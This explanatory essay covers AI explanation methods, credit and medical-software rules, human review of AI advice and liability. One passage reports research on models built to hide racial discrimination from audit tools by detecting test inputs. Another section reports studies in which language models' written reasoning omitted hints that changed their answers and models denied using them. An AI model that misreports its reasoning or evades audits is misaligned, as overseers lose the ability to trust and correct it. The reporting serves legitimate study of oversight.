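In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 people who use explanation methods in their work. Most had often seen different methods produce conflicting explanations of the same output, and many chose between them by rules of thumb or personal preference. Some disagreement is expected because a counterfactual and a Shapley share measure different things. But a client who gets only one explanation will not know whether another method would have ranked a different factor first.

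Explanations can also be unstable. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed in 2018 that popular methods could give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. If two clients differ by €100 in savings and both get 70 percent, but age is the main factor in one explanation and income in the other, the adviser should not base a conversation with either client on the stated reason.

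Averages can hide a factor's effect completely. Suppose a model raises the recommendation by 10 points for men over 60 and lowers it by 10 points for women over 60. A chart of the average effect of being over 60, drawn from equal numbers of men and women, would show no effect. Hansen and Loftus (2023) warn in *Model-Agnostic Auditing* that this can happen in charts that plot a model's average output against one input. In their hiring simulation, older applicants of one gender were more likely to get an interview, and older applicants of the other were less likely. The applicants were also unrepresentative, because 63 percent of one gender applied and only 23 percent of the other. These charts can show only the model's own inputs, so they may also miss discrimination through a stand-in for gender, such as years of experience. Hansen and Loftus tested only charts of this kind and left Shapley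 methods for later work.

A dishonest vendor could hide a factor from explanation tools. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but appeared harmless when examined with two popular tools, one of them based on Shapley values. These tools feed a model artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases and send them to a harmless model, while real people's cases went to the discriminatory one.

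### Checking explanations from outside

Clients who distrust the vendor could pool their recommendations and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple rule and the range of cases in which the rule should hold. For example, the vendor might explain that clients aged 60 to 62 with three to five years to retirement and a high tolerance for losses get at least 65 percent. Anyone who knows of other clients in that range can count how many got less.

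Halving the share of clients who fall within the range roughly doubles the number of cases needed. If the range covers one client in 1,000, the firm's 20,000 yearly recommendations will include about 20 for comparison. If it covers one in 20,000, the client who asked may be the only one.

Narrow ranges may be unavoidable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an artificial dataset. At certain points in it, any explanation that draws a straight boundary between yes and no either is wrong for at least a sixth of the range it covers or covers no more than 3^(1 − *d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 inputs, or about one of the firm's clients a year, and one in 1.16 billion with 20. They conclude that groups of users without access to a model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy.

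A firm with a test environment is in a better position than the auditor in the proofs, who receives a random sample of cases, because the firm can invent clients who resemble the one in question. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also think that rules covering broad ranges can be useful and checkable when a model has only a few inputs. Their results do not cover Shapley methods. *XAudit* (2022) found that honest explanations can reduce the average number of queries an audit needs, but left incorrect explanations for future research.

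Even a consistent set of explanations could be false. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour can tell each of them that their shoes are wrong, and nobody will find out until someone with the same shoes gets in. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) argues that auditors should expect this kind of deception, citing the carmaker that built vehicles to lower their emissions when they detected a test. More disclosure makes an audit more efficient but also gives the company more opportunities to mislead. The paper therefore calls for outside verification of whatever a company discloses, for example through legal powers to obtain data from its servers.

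### Reasoning written by a language model

Many language models generate written reasoning before they answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, so people may take it for a record of how the model reached the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. In the rest, the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer. Similarly, if an adviser typed "the client is keen on shares" into the notes, a model could recommend a higher percentage of shares because of that remark but mention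 only the client's retirement date in its explanation.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found inconsistencies without adding hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then separately asked the reverse question. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. In their 2025 results, the rate ranged from 13 percent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model that rarely contradicted itself in this study often failed to mention a hint in the other, so a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on another.

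Asking the model directly is unreliable. William Walden extended the hint experiment in January 2026 and found that reasoning models denied using hints even when his tests showed they had.

Written reasoning is still informative in some cases. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a model's reasoning was much more revealing when the model could not solve the task without writing out the steps. In March 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, only 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.9 percent for its final answers. The reasoning was therefore harder to disguise than the answer at the time, but larger models had more control over their reasoning, so this may not last.

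Customers may see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can omit an important sentence. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the original text and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google and Anthropic have also shown summaries for some models.

An adviser can use either text as a list of claims to test. If the text attributes 70 percent to the client's "long investment horizon", the adviser should first check that description against the actual horizon of four years, which is not long. The adviser should then shorten the horizon and run the case again several times. If the percentage doesn't change, the stated reason is suspect. The adviser can also remove the remark about being keen on shares, to test a reason that the text didn't mention.

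### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives people a right to know why they were refused a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell a consumer about a refusal. The lender must either state the specific, principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

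The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if it looks odd. Neither text has an exception for trade secrets, so a bank that licenses a secret scoring model needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the true reasons for each refusal.

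The applicant still learns fairly little. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender also has some choice in how it selects the principal reasons. It may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80 points and the applicant has 50.

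| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Recent loans | 30 | 50 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short for the job and 20 for recent loans, so recent loans rank first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 25 and 15, so the job ranks first. The regulation accepts both methods. A lender could avoid the problem here by listing both factors, but if it used twenty factors and listed only four, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant is told about.

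The CFPB used to explain what this meant for AI. In a May 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that ticking a box on the bureau's sample form was sufficient only if the reason was specific and one of the principal ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, through a Federal Register notice (2025) on 12 May 2025. It cited the burden on companies and its own plan to reduce enforcement, and noted that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

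The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal. The changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026, listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concern other subjects and left the duty in place. The most important change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harmed a protected group. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to intervene. Statements of reasons cannot replace the effects test, because each refused applicant might receive an accurate reason, such as recent loans, and still have no way of knowing that the model refuses one group twice as often as another.

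*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message as the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. The similar numbers suggest a possible mix-up, so a lender should find the new circular itself before relying on it. Regulation B is the safer basis for a vendor contract.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

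In medicine, the person who needs the explanation is often the doctor deciding whether to follow the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress excluded software that supports health professionals' decisions from this regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

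In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the FDA says the developer should state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how it built the software, which data it used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected values. In one example, software for patients with a chronic lung disease uses age and daily step count, compares the patient with similar people, and warns the doctor about days with no step data.

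The FDA expects this background "whether or not it is proprietary". A developer can keep its code and weights secret as long as the doctor can understand the basis of the recommendation. If the doctor cannot, the software fails the test and counts as a medical device. The developer may still be able to sell it, but the FDA can apply its rules for devices, which may include a review before sale. This arrangement is sensible as long as the FDA has the staff to apply those rules.

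The FDA does not think a doctor has time to review the basis of urgent advice, so it treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device even if the developer publishes everything about it. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

The guidance is not binding, and it leaves some cases unclear. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the 2022 version seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet", with no clear way to protect proprietary information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists proprietary algorithms among the questions the FDA has still not resolved. A developer whose software matches patients to published treatment guidelines can show the doctor the guideline, but a developer whose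 software relies on a secret pattern in patient records has nothing comparable to show and would be wise to ask the FDA before assuming the software is exempt.

Passing the test does not make the advice right, and the doctor still has to judge it using the material provided. The same list would suit the share model well. An adviser would have better grounds to question the 70 percent from knowing that the vendor had tested the model mostly on people under 60, and that this client's debts were missing, than from a list of Shapley shares.

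### Models simple enough to publish

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain secret or incomprehensible ones. An explanation from a second, simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the first, because otherwise the institution could use the simpler model instead. An explanation that matched the share model 90 percent of the time would mislead about 2,000 of the firm's clients a year.

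Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. On data from a Florida county, a one-sentence rule was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Because the rule is public, a defendant can check every fact in it and can also object to the rule itself, as many people would to its use of sex and age.

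The common objection that simple models are less accurate is strong for images, sound and free text, where the best models are enormous. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and debts, where she found that the difference in accuracy was often small or absent. She accepts that good simple models can take more effort to build. Vendors also have less incentive to build them, because few firms would pay €100,000 a year for a rule they could easily copy.

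A secret model can be worth using if it is more accurate, but the firm should calculate how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a published one. In the earlier example, 667 of the secret share model's unsuitable recommendations got past the advisers' check each year. If a published model gave unsuitable advice in 9 percent of cases instead of 8.3 percent (one in twelve), advisers would have to catch 63 percent of its mistakes, rather than 60, to keep that number the same. Advisers who can see the whole calculation might manage that, though the firm would have to test it. A large gap in accuracy would be much harder to make up through better checking.

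Rudin also proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A buyer can ask for the same comparison, preferably on its own past cases. A vendor that has never built a simple model cannot know that one would be less accurate.

### SCHUFA's published score

Germany is now testing the idea on a large scale. SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, kept the details of its scoring secret for decades. It introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 (BBVA, *The new SCHUFA score*). *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that SCHUFA discloses the criteria and that people can calculate their own score. The score uses 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points, according to Particle.news' *March Rule Changes Hit German Consumers*. The criteria SCHUFA announced before the launch included missed payments, the age of a person's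 oldest credit card and time at the current address.

Someone with a low score can now redo the calculation, find the criterion on which they lost the most points and check the record behind it. If SCHUFA has the wrong date for a credit card, the person can work out how many points they lost because of it. This explains the score much better than a Shapley share does, because it is the actual calculation. But it does not prove that the points are fair or that they predict who will repay. Points for staying at one address, for example, favour people who rarely move over those who move for work. The public can now argue about whether that is reasonable, which was difficult when only SCHUFA knew the calculation.

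Criticism of the company has continued since it introduced the new score. A written question in the Bundestag, the German parliament, cited reports that people's credit ratings had changed because of the switch. A changed rating may still be correct, but it can affect whether someone gets a loan, a flat or a phone contract. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) points out that when a score largely decides whether a company signs a contract, European law treats the score as an automated decision and gives the person concerned rights.

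A published score explains a decision only if the lender used it. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, and only eight of its 100 largest score customers. The company expected about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching. Someone refused by a bank should therefore ask which score it used before recalculating the new one.

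## Making a person responsible and checking that the review is real

Someone has to answer for the 70 percent if it turns out to be bad advice, whatever explanation the 61-year-old client gets. The law generally holds the firm or professional who gave the advice responsible. A model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, and it is the firm that chose the model, earns the fee and can stop using it. Being responsible gives the firm a reason to check the advice, but the check will catch little if the adviser who signs off the percentage knows nothing about the model and has two minutes per client.

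### Rules for financial advisers

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, applies the same duties to automated advice as to advice from a person. Its guide *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016, updated March 2022) mainly concerns services with no human adviser, but firms that combine a tool with advisers should consider it too. In one example, a licensed firm hires "Company A" to build its advice tool, including the algorithm. The licensed firm still gives the advice, so it has to monitor the algorithm and act in the clients' best interests. Company A does not need a licence, because it does not advise the clients.

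ASIC expects at least one person at the firm to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, but not necessarily the code. This is realistic for a secret model because a vendor can explain that its model ignores debts without handing over any weights. The firm also needs someone, possibly a different person, who can judge the quality of the advice. It can hire outsiders for either job, but its own people must still understand what the outsiders do.

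The firm should test the algorithm before the first client uses it and regularly afterwards, and keep records of changes for seven years. Reviewers should look at samples of the advice, more often at the start and after each change, and use their judgement rather than tick boxes. If an error is likely to cause losses or break the law, the firm should stop giving the advice until it has fixed the error. It should also find the clients who received bad advice and compensate those who lost money, and it may have to notify the regulator within 30 days.

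ASIC expects firms to have documents that set out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, with its decision rules where relevant, which could cause trouble with a secretive vendor. It accepts that firms may comply in other ways, but a firm that departs from the guide is more likely to face questions. Firms would be wise to show the vendor the guide before signing the licence.

ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, holds a firm's top management responsible for the firm's decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools" (*On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). Managers need an appropriate understanding of how their firm uses AI, including when employees consult ChatGPT without permission. The firm should check information before it goes into a tool, check the advice that comes out, and test how the tool performs in extreme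 markets.

ESMA warns that clients and firms may rely too much on AI, and that staff at every level may be unable to understand a black box. It doesn't ban such tools or exempt them from the rules. It expects firms to keep records of the data sources, the algorithms and any changes, but a firm using a secret model can do this only in part. ESMA's statement is initial guidance on existing law, so it leaves open how much a firm must know about an algorithm it bought.

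### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association took a similar position in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. They may not leave work that calls for professional judgement entirely to the tool. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate need not reread every contract in a large set. Managers at law firms should set policies on AI and train their staff. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own rules for lawyers.

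Courts have dealt most visibly with lawyers who cite cases that a chatbot invented. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026. In a lawsuit against the city, the lawyer had cited four cases that did not exist. When a federal judge asked for copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that contained none of the four, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked at a hearing. The judge imposed a $7,500 penalty. The suspension was also for serious neglect of other clients, so it does not show how the court would punish the invented cases alone.

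The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*. Besides nonexistent cases, the submissions contained invented paragraphs attributed to real judgments, and real cases that contradicted the lawyer's argument. The Ohio lawyer had also misrepresented seven real cases. Checking that each case exists would have missed these errors. The court expects lawyers to check AI-generated references and arguments against authoritative sources such as its own database.

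Courts around the world had written roughly 712 decisions on such material by late December 2025, about 90 percent of them in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Damien Charlotin, the researcher behind that count, had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total has more than tripled, but the pace is slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light. He largely credits better AI tools for the slowdown, and doesn't think the total is very high, all things considered.

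The database contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often lawyers miss them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. That study tested products from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The library also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

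### What the responsible person must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the institution to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

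These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't cover the share model. The firm can still use them as a checklist.

| The adviser must be able to | At the advisory firm | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model's limits | Knows that the vendor tested few people over 60 | Training covers only which buttons to press |
| See the evidence | Can open the logged inputs, the client's file and the list of known failures | Sees only the percentage |
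| Take the time | Has time to check the client's limits and phone the client | Bonuses depend on the number of files closed |
| Depart from the advice | Can recommend 35 percent instead of 80 | Rejecting needs a manager's approval, but accepting doesn't |
| Stop its use | Can have the model suspended for a group of clients the same day | Only the vendor can switch it off |

An adviser may have full authority to change the AI's advice and still find it easier to accept it. If changing a percentage takes a two-page form and accepting it takes one click, even a careful adviser will let doubtful cases through when busy. The firm could ask for a short reason whether the adviser changes the percentage or accepts it.

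A bank can also take on more responsibility than it meant to. Under Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an institution that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market counts as its provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. A bank that relabels a vendor's credit score could have to give authorities technical documentation it has never seen.

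### When the score is the decision

In the European Union, a model's output may still count as an automated decision even if an employee approves it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies used to assume that they could avoid these restrictions by having a person take the last step. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA's credit scores.

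A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The Hesse state data protection authority declined to intervene, so she went to court.

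The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know the method.

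A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. Suppose 1,000 applicants at one bank score below the threshold and employees still lend to 12 of them. At another bank, employees look at payslips and savings and lend to 250 of 1,000 such applicants. The first bank would have trouble arguing that its employees decide. A high rate of agreement is not conclusive, though, because the score could be right about nearly everyone. The first bank could strengthen its case by showing that applicants with strong payslips got loans despite low scores. European data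 protection authorities had already warned in 2017 that human involvement must be more than token, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

It is less clear what the judgment means for the share model. The vendor could argue that a recommendation is not a decision, because the client is free to ignore it. That argument would be much weaker if the firm managed the client's money and moved it into shares as soon as an adviser clicked "approve".

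### Do people catch wrong advice?

The experimental evidence is discouraging, even for trained professionals. The Pakistani doctors whose accuracy fell when a chatbot's advice contained deliberate errors had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its answers critically.

Consultants did no better with a business recommendation. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. About half had to use financial data and interviews to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong convincingly. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had a short training session in using it. The training may have made them more confident in the tool.

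In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 127 law students did six legal tasks, some without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources. Both tools made the students faster and generally improved their work. But the work they handed in after using o1-preview contained more invented material that they had not caught. With Vincent AI, the amount was about the same as without AI. A tool that shows its sources may therefore help more than a reminder to be careful.

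Explanations of the output have helped less than one might hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2023 on cases of patients with breathing failure. Some saw predictions from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Half also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, the explanations often highlighted something irrelevant.

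| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73 percent without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanation recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong. An adviser who reads that the model chose 70 percent "because of the client's high tolerance for losses" may feel that somebody has already done the check.

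More accurate models can also make people less attentive. Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better model spent less time on each application and judged them less accurately. If the vendor improves the share model, the firm should retest its advisers as well as the model.

### When the model does better alone

The human reviewer is sometimes worse at the task than the AI. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors six difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning and those with only the usual reference material scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were prepared written summaries, so the trial did not test who would be better at questioning or examining a patient.

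In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to trust it, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

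Mandatory review can therefore do harm. Suppose that 5 percent of the share model's 20,000 yearly recommendations are wrong, which would be 1,000. Let *c* be the proportion of wrong recommendations that advisers catch and replace with good ones, and *f* the proportion of the 19,000 good ones that they replace with bad ones. Review reduces the number of clients with bad advice only if

1,000 × *c* > 19,000 × *f*, so *f* < *c* / 19.

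Advisers who catch 30 percent of the errors still add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about 1.6 percent of the good recommendations. This limit falls as the model improves, to 0.3 percent for a model that is wrong in only 1 percent of cases.

Dropping the review would go too far for the share model, because the adviser may know facts that were never entered into it, such as the daughter's flat or the loan at 9 percent. Clients may also want to talk to someone before moving their savings, and the law may give them that right. It makes more sense to have advisers check what they can judge better than the model can, such as whether the facts are complete and whether the advice breaks a limit the client set. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reached a related conclusion from an experiment with radiologists in 2023. They found that it was usually better to give a case either to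 the AI or to a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI help, because the radiologists were bad at combining the AI's information with their own.

### Measuring the review

A firm can use the acceptance rate to work out the largest share of wrong recommendations its advisers could be catching. If advisers accept 98 percent of the 20,000 recommendations, they reject 400. Even if every rejection is justified, at least 600 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations get through. The catch rate cannot exceed the proportion rejected divided by the proportion wrong, here 2 percent / 5 percent = 40 percent. To calculate this limit, the firm needs an estimate of the error rate, which it can get by having senior advisers review a random sample of files without seeing the first adviser's decision.

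The real catch rate may be much lower than 40 percent. The firm can measure it by preparing 40 recommendations that are clearly wrong for the client, mixing them with the normal work over several months, and stopping any that an adviser approves from reaching the client. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage inspectors' X-ray screens. The firm should tell advisers that the tests exist, but not which files are tests.

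If the advisers catch 12 of the 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 45 percent. At that rate, about 700 of the 1,000 real errors would get through, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 550 to 820. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the firm would need to plant about 320 errors.

Of the 400 rejections, about 300 would then be bad recommendations and 100 would be good ones that an adviser changed. Even if all 100 changes made the advice unsuitable, review would reduce the number of clients with bad advice from 1,000 to 800. At three minutes each, the 20,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, or five hours for every client spared. That may be worth the money, but it is a modest result for a process the firm might describe to its regulator as "full human oversight".

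The average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose the advisers caught 11 of 20 planted errors in which the advice exceeded a client's stated loss limit, but only one of 20 in which it didn't account for a debt. Ordinary software could catch every error of the first kind, so the firm needs its advisers to get better at catching the second. The firm should therefore plant errors that its software cannot catch.

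The planted errors should also be rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A training day with errors in half the files would make the advisers look much better at catching errors than they are in their ordinary work.

The firm can also estimate how many errors its advisers miss without planting any, by having two advisers independently review the same 1,000 files. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second adviser found six of the first one's 20, or 30 percent. If the second adviser catches 30 percent of all errors, the files contain about 15 / 0.3 = 50. Together they found 29, so about 21 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both advisers are likely to miss the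 same difficult cases.

The firm can check whether advisers think for themselves by having them write down their own percentage for a random sample of clients before they see the model's. If an adviser writes 40, sees 70 and approves 70 without giving a reason, the model has probably replaced the adviser's judgement. A good reason might be that the adviser had overlooked a pension.

Review time is a cruder measure, but it can expose the worst cases. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and described the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests.

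None of these figures should become a target. If the firm tells advisers to reject at least 5 percent of recommendations, some will meet the quota by making trivial changes, such as lowering 70 percent to 69.

### Blame without access

An adviser could reasonably object to taking the blame for a model they weren't allowed to examine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He warned that such policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies shift the blame. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show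 that the proposed oversight works, before introducing the algorithm.

The firm should match each person's responsibility to what they could have known. The adviser should keep some responsibility, because some errors are easy to catch from the client's file. An adviser who passes on advice to put 80 percent of a client's money in shares, when the client cannot afford to lose more than €30,000, has missed a problem that takes a minute to calculate. The adviser could not have known that the vendor trained the model mostly on rising markets, but the manager who bought the model could have asked. If the vendor knew about a fault and kept quiet, the vendor deserves most of the blame.

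Courts sometimes treat people responsible for the same AI errors differently. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The lack of time didn't excuse him entirely, since the judge still found a violation.

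An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The firm can promise to pay claims against an adviser who followed its procedures, and the vendor can promise to cover the firm for faults the firm could not have found. The vendor's promise should be exempt from the liability cap, because the usual cap of a year's fees would make it nearly worthless. The promise also depends on the vendor having enough money to pay. An indemnity covers only financial losses, so it cannot restore a suspended lawyer's licence.

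Without an indemnity, a firm might still be able to claim against the vendor. Lawyers quoted by Money Management, an Australian trade publication, think this depends on the contract and the root cause of the fault. This is a problem when the model is secret, because the vendor holds the evidence about the cause. The contract could require both sides to treat a serious error as the vendor's fault if the vendor refuses to let an independent expert see its logs afterward.

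Shared liability goes further, because the client can claim from either the firm or the vendor without finding out which of them caused the loss. The firm and the vendor then divide the cost between them. A vendor that expects to pay part of the loss also has more reason to test its model on older clients and to warn the firm about faults. But licence fees would be higher, and some small vendors might leave the market.

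Insurance may cover less than the firm expects. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat the losses of many clients from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. If a fault costs 1,000 clients €5,000 each and the policy pays up to €1 million per claim, the firm has to pay the other €4 million. Combining the losses can also help the firm. If the firm had to pay the first €10,000 of each claim itself, the insurer would pay nothing on 1,000 separate claims of €5,000.

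Giving management a duty to make the review work is probably the best remedy for advisers, because only management can change the contract, the workload and the choice of model. ESMA's statement already points in this direction. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of their own management and staff, but not those of the advisory firm. A named director at the firm could sign a statement before the launch that advisers have the training, evidence, time and authority to reject a recommendation. The director would receive the catch rate every quarter and, if it fell below a preset level, would have to suspend the model for the clients concerned or change the review. If 28 of 40 planted errors got through and the director changed nothing, an adviser who missed the next real one would have a good defence against a charge of carelessness.

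## Challenging advice when the vendor claims a trade secret

A client who distrusts the 70 percent has no contract with the vendor, no test environment and no power to suspend the model, but does have legal rights. It makes sense to start with the least expensive ones. The client should ask the firm for the data and the reasons, check them for contradictions, and make the firm justify anything it withholds. If that doesn't settle the matter, the client can go to a regulator or a court and ask for a confidential inspection of whatever is still secret.

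### What a client can do without a lawyer

In the European Union, a firm generally has a month to answer a request for personal data, and the first copy is free. The client should ask for the log of the recommendation and the source of each input. If the log shows a wrong input, such as 2040 when the client said 2030, that error may be enough to settle the dispute.

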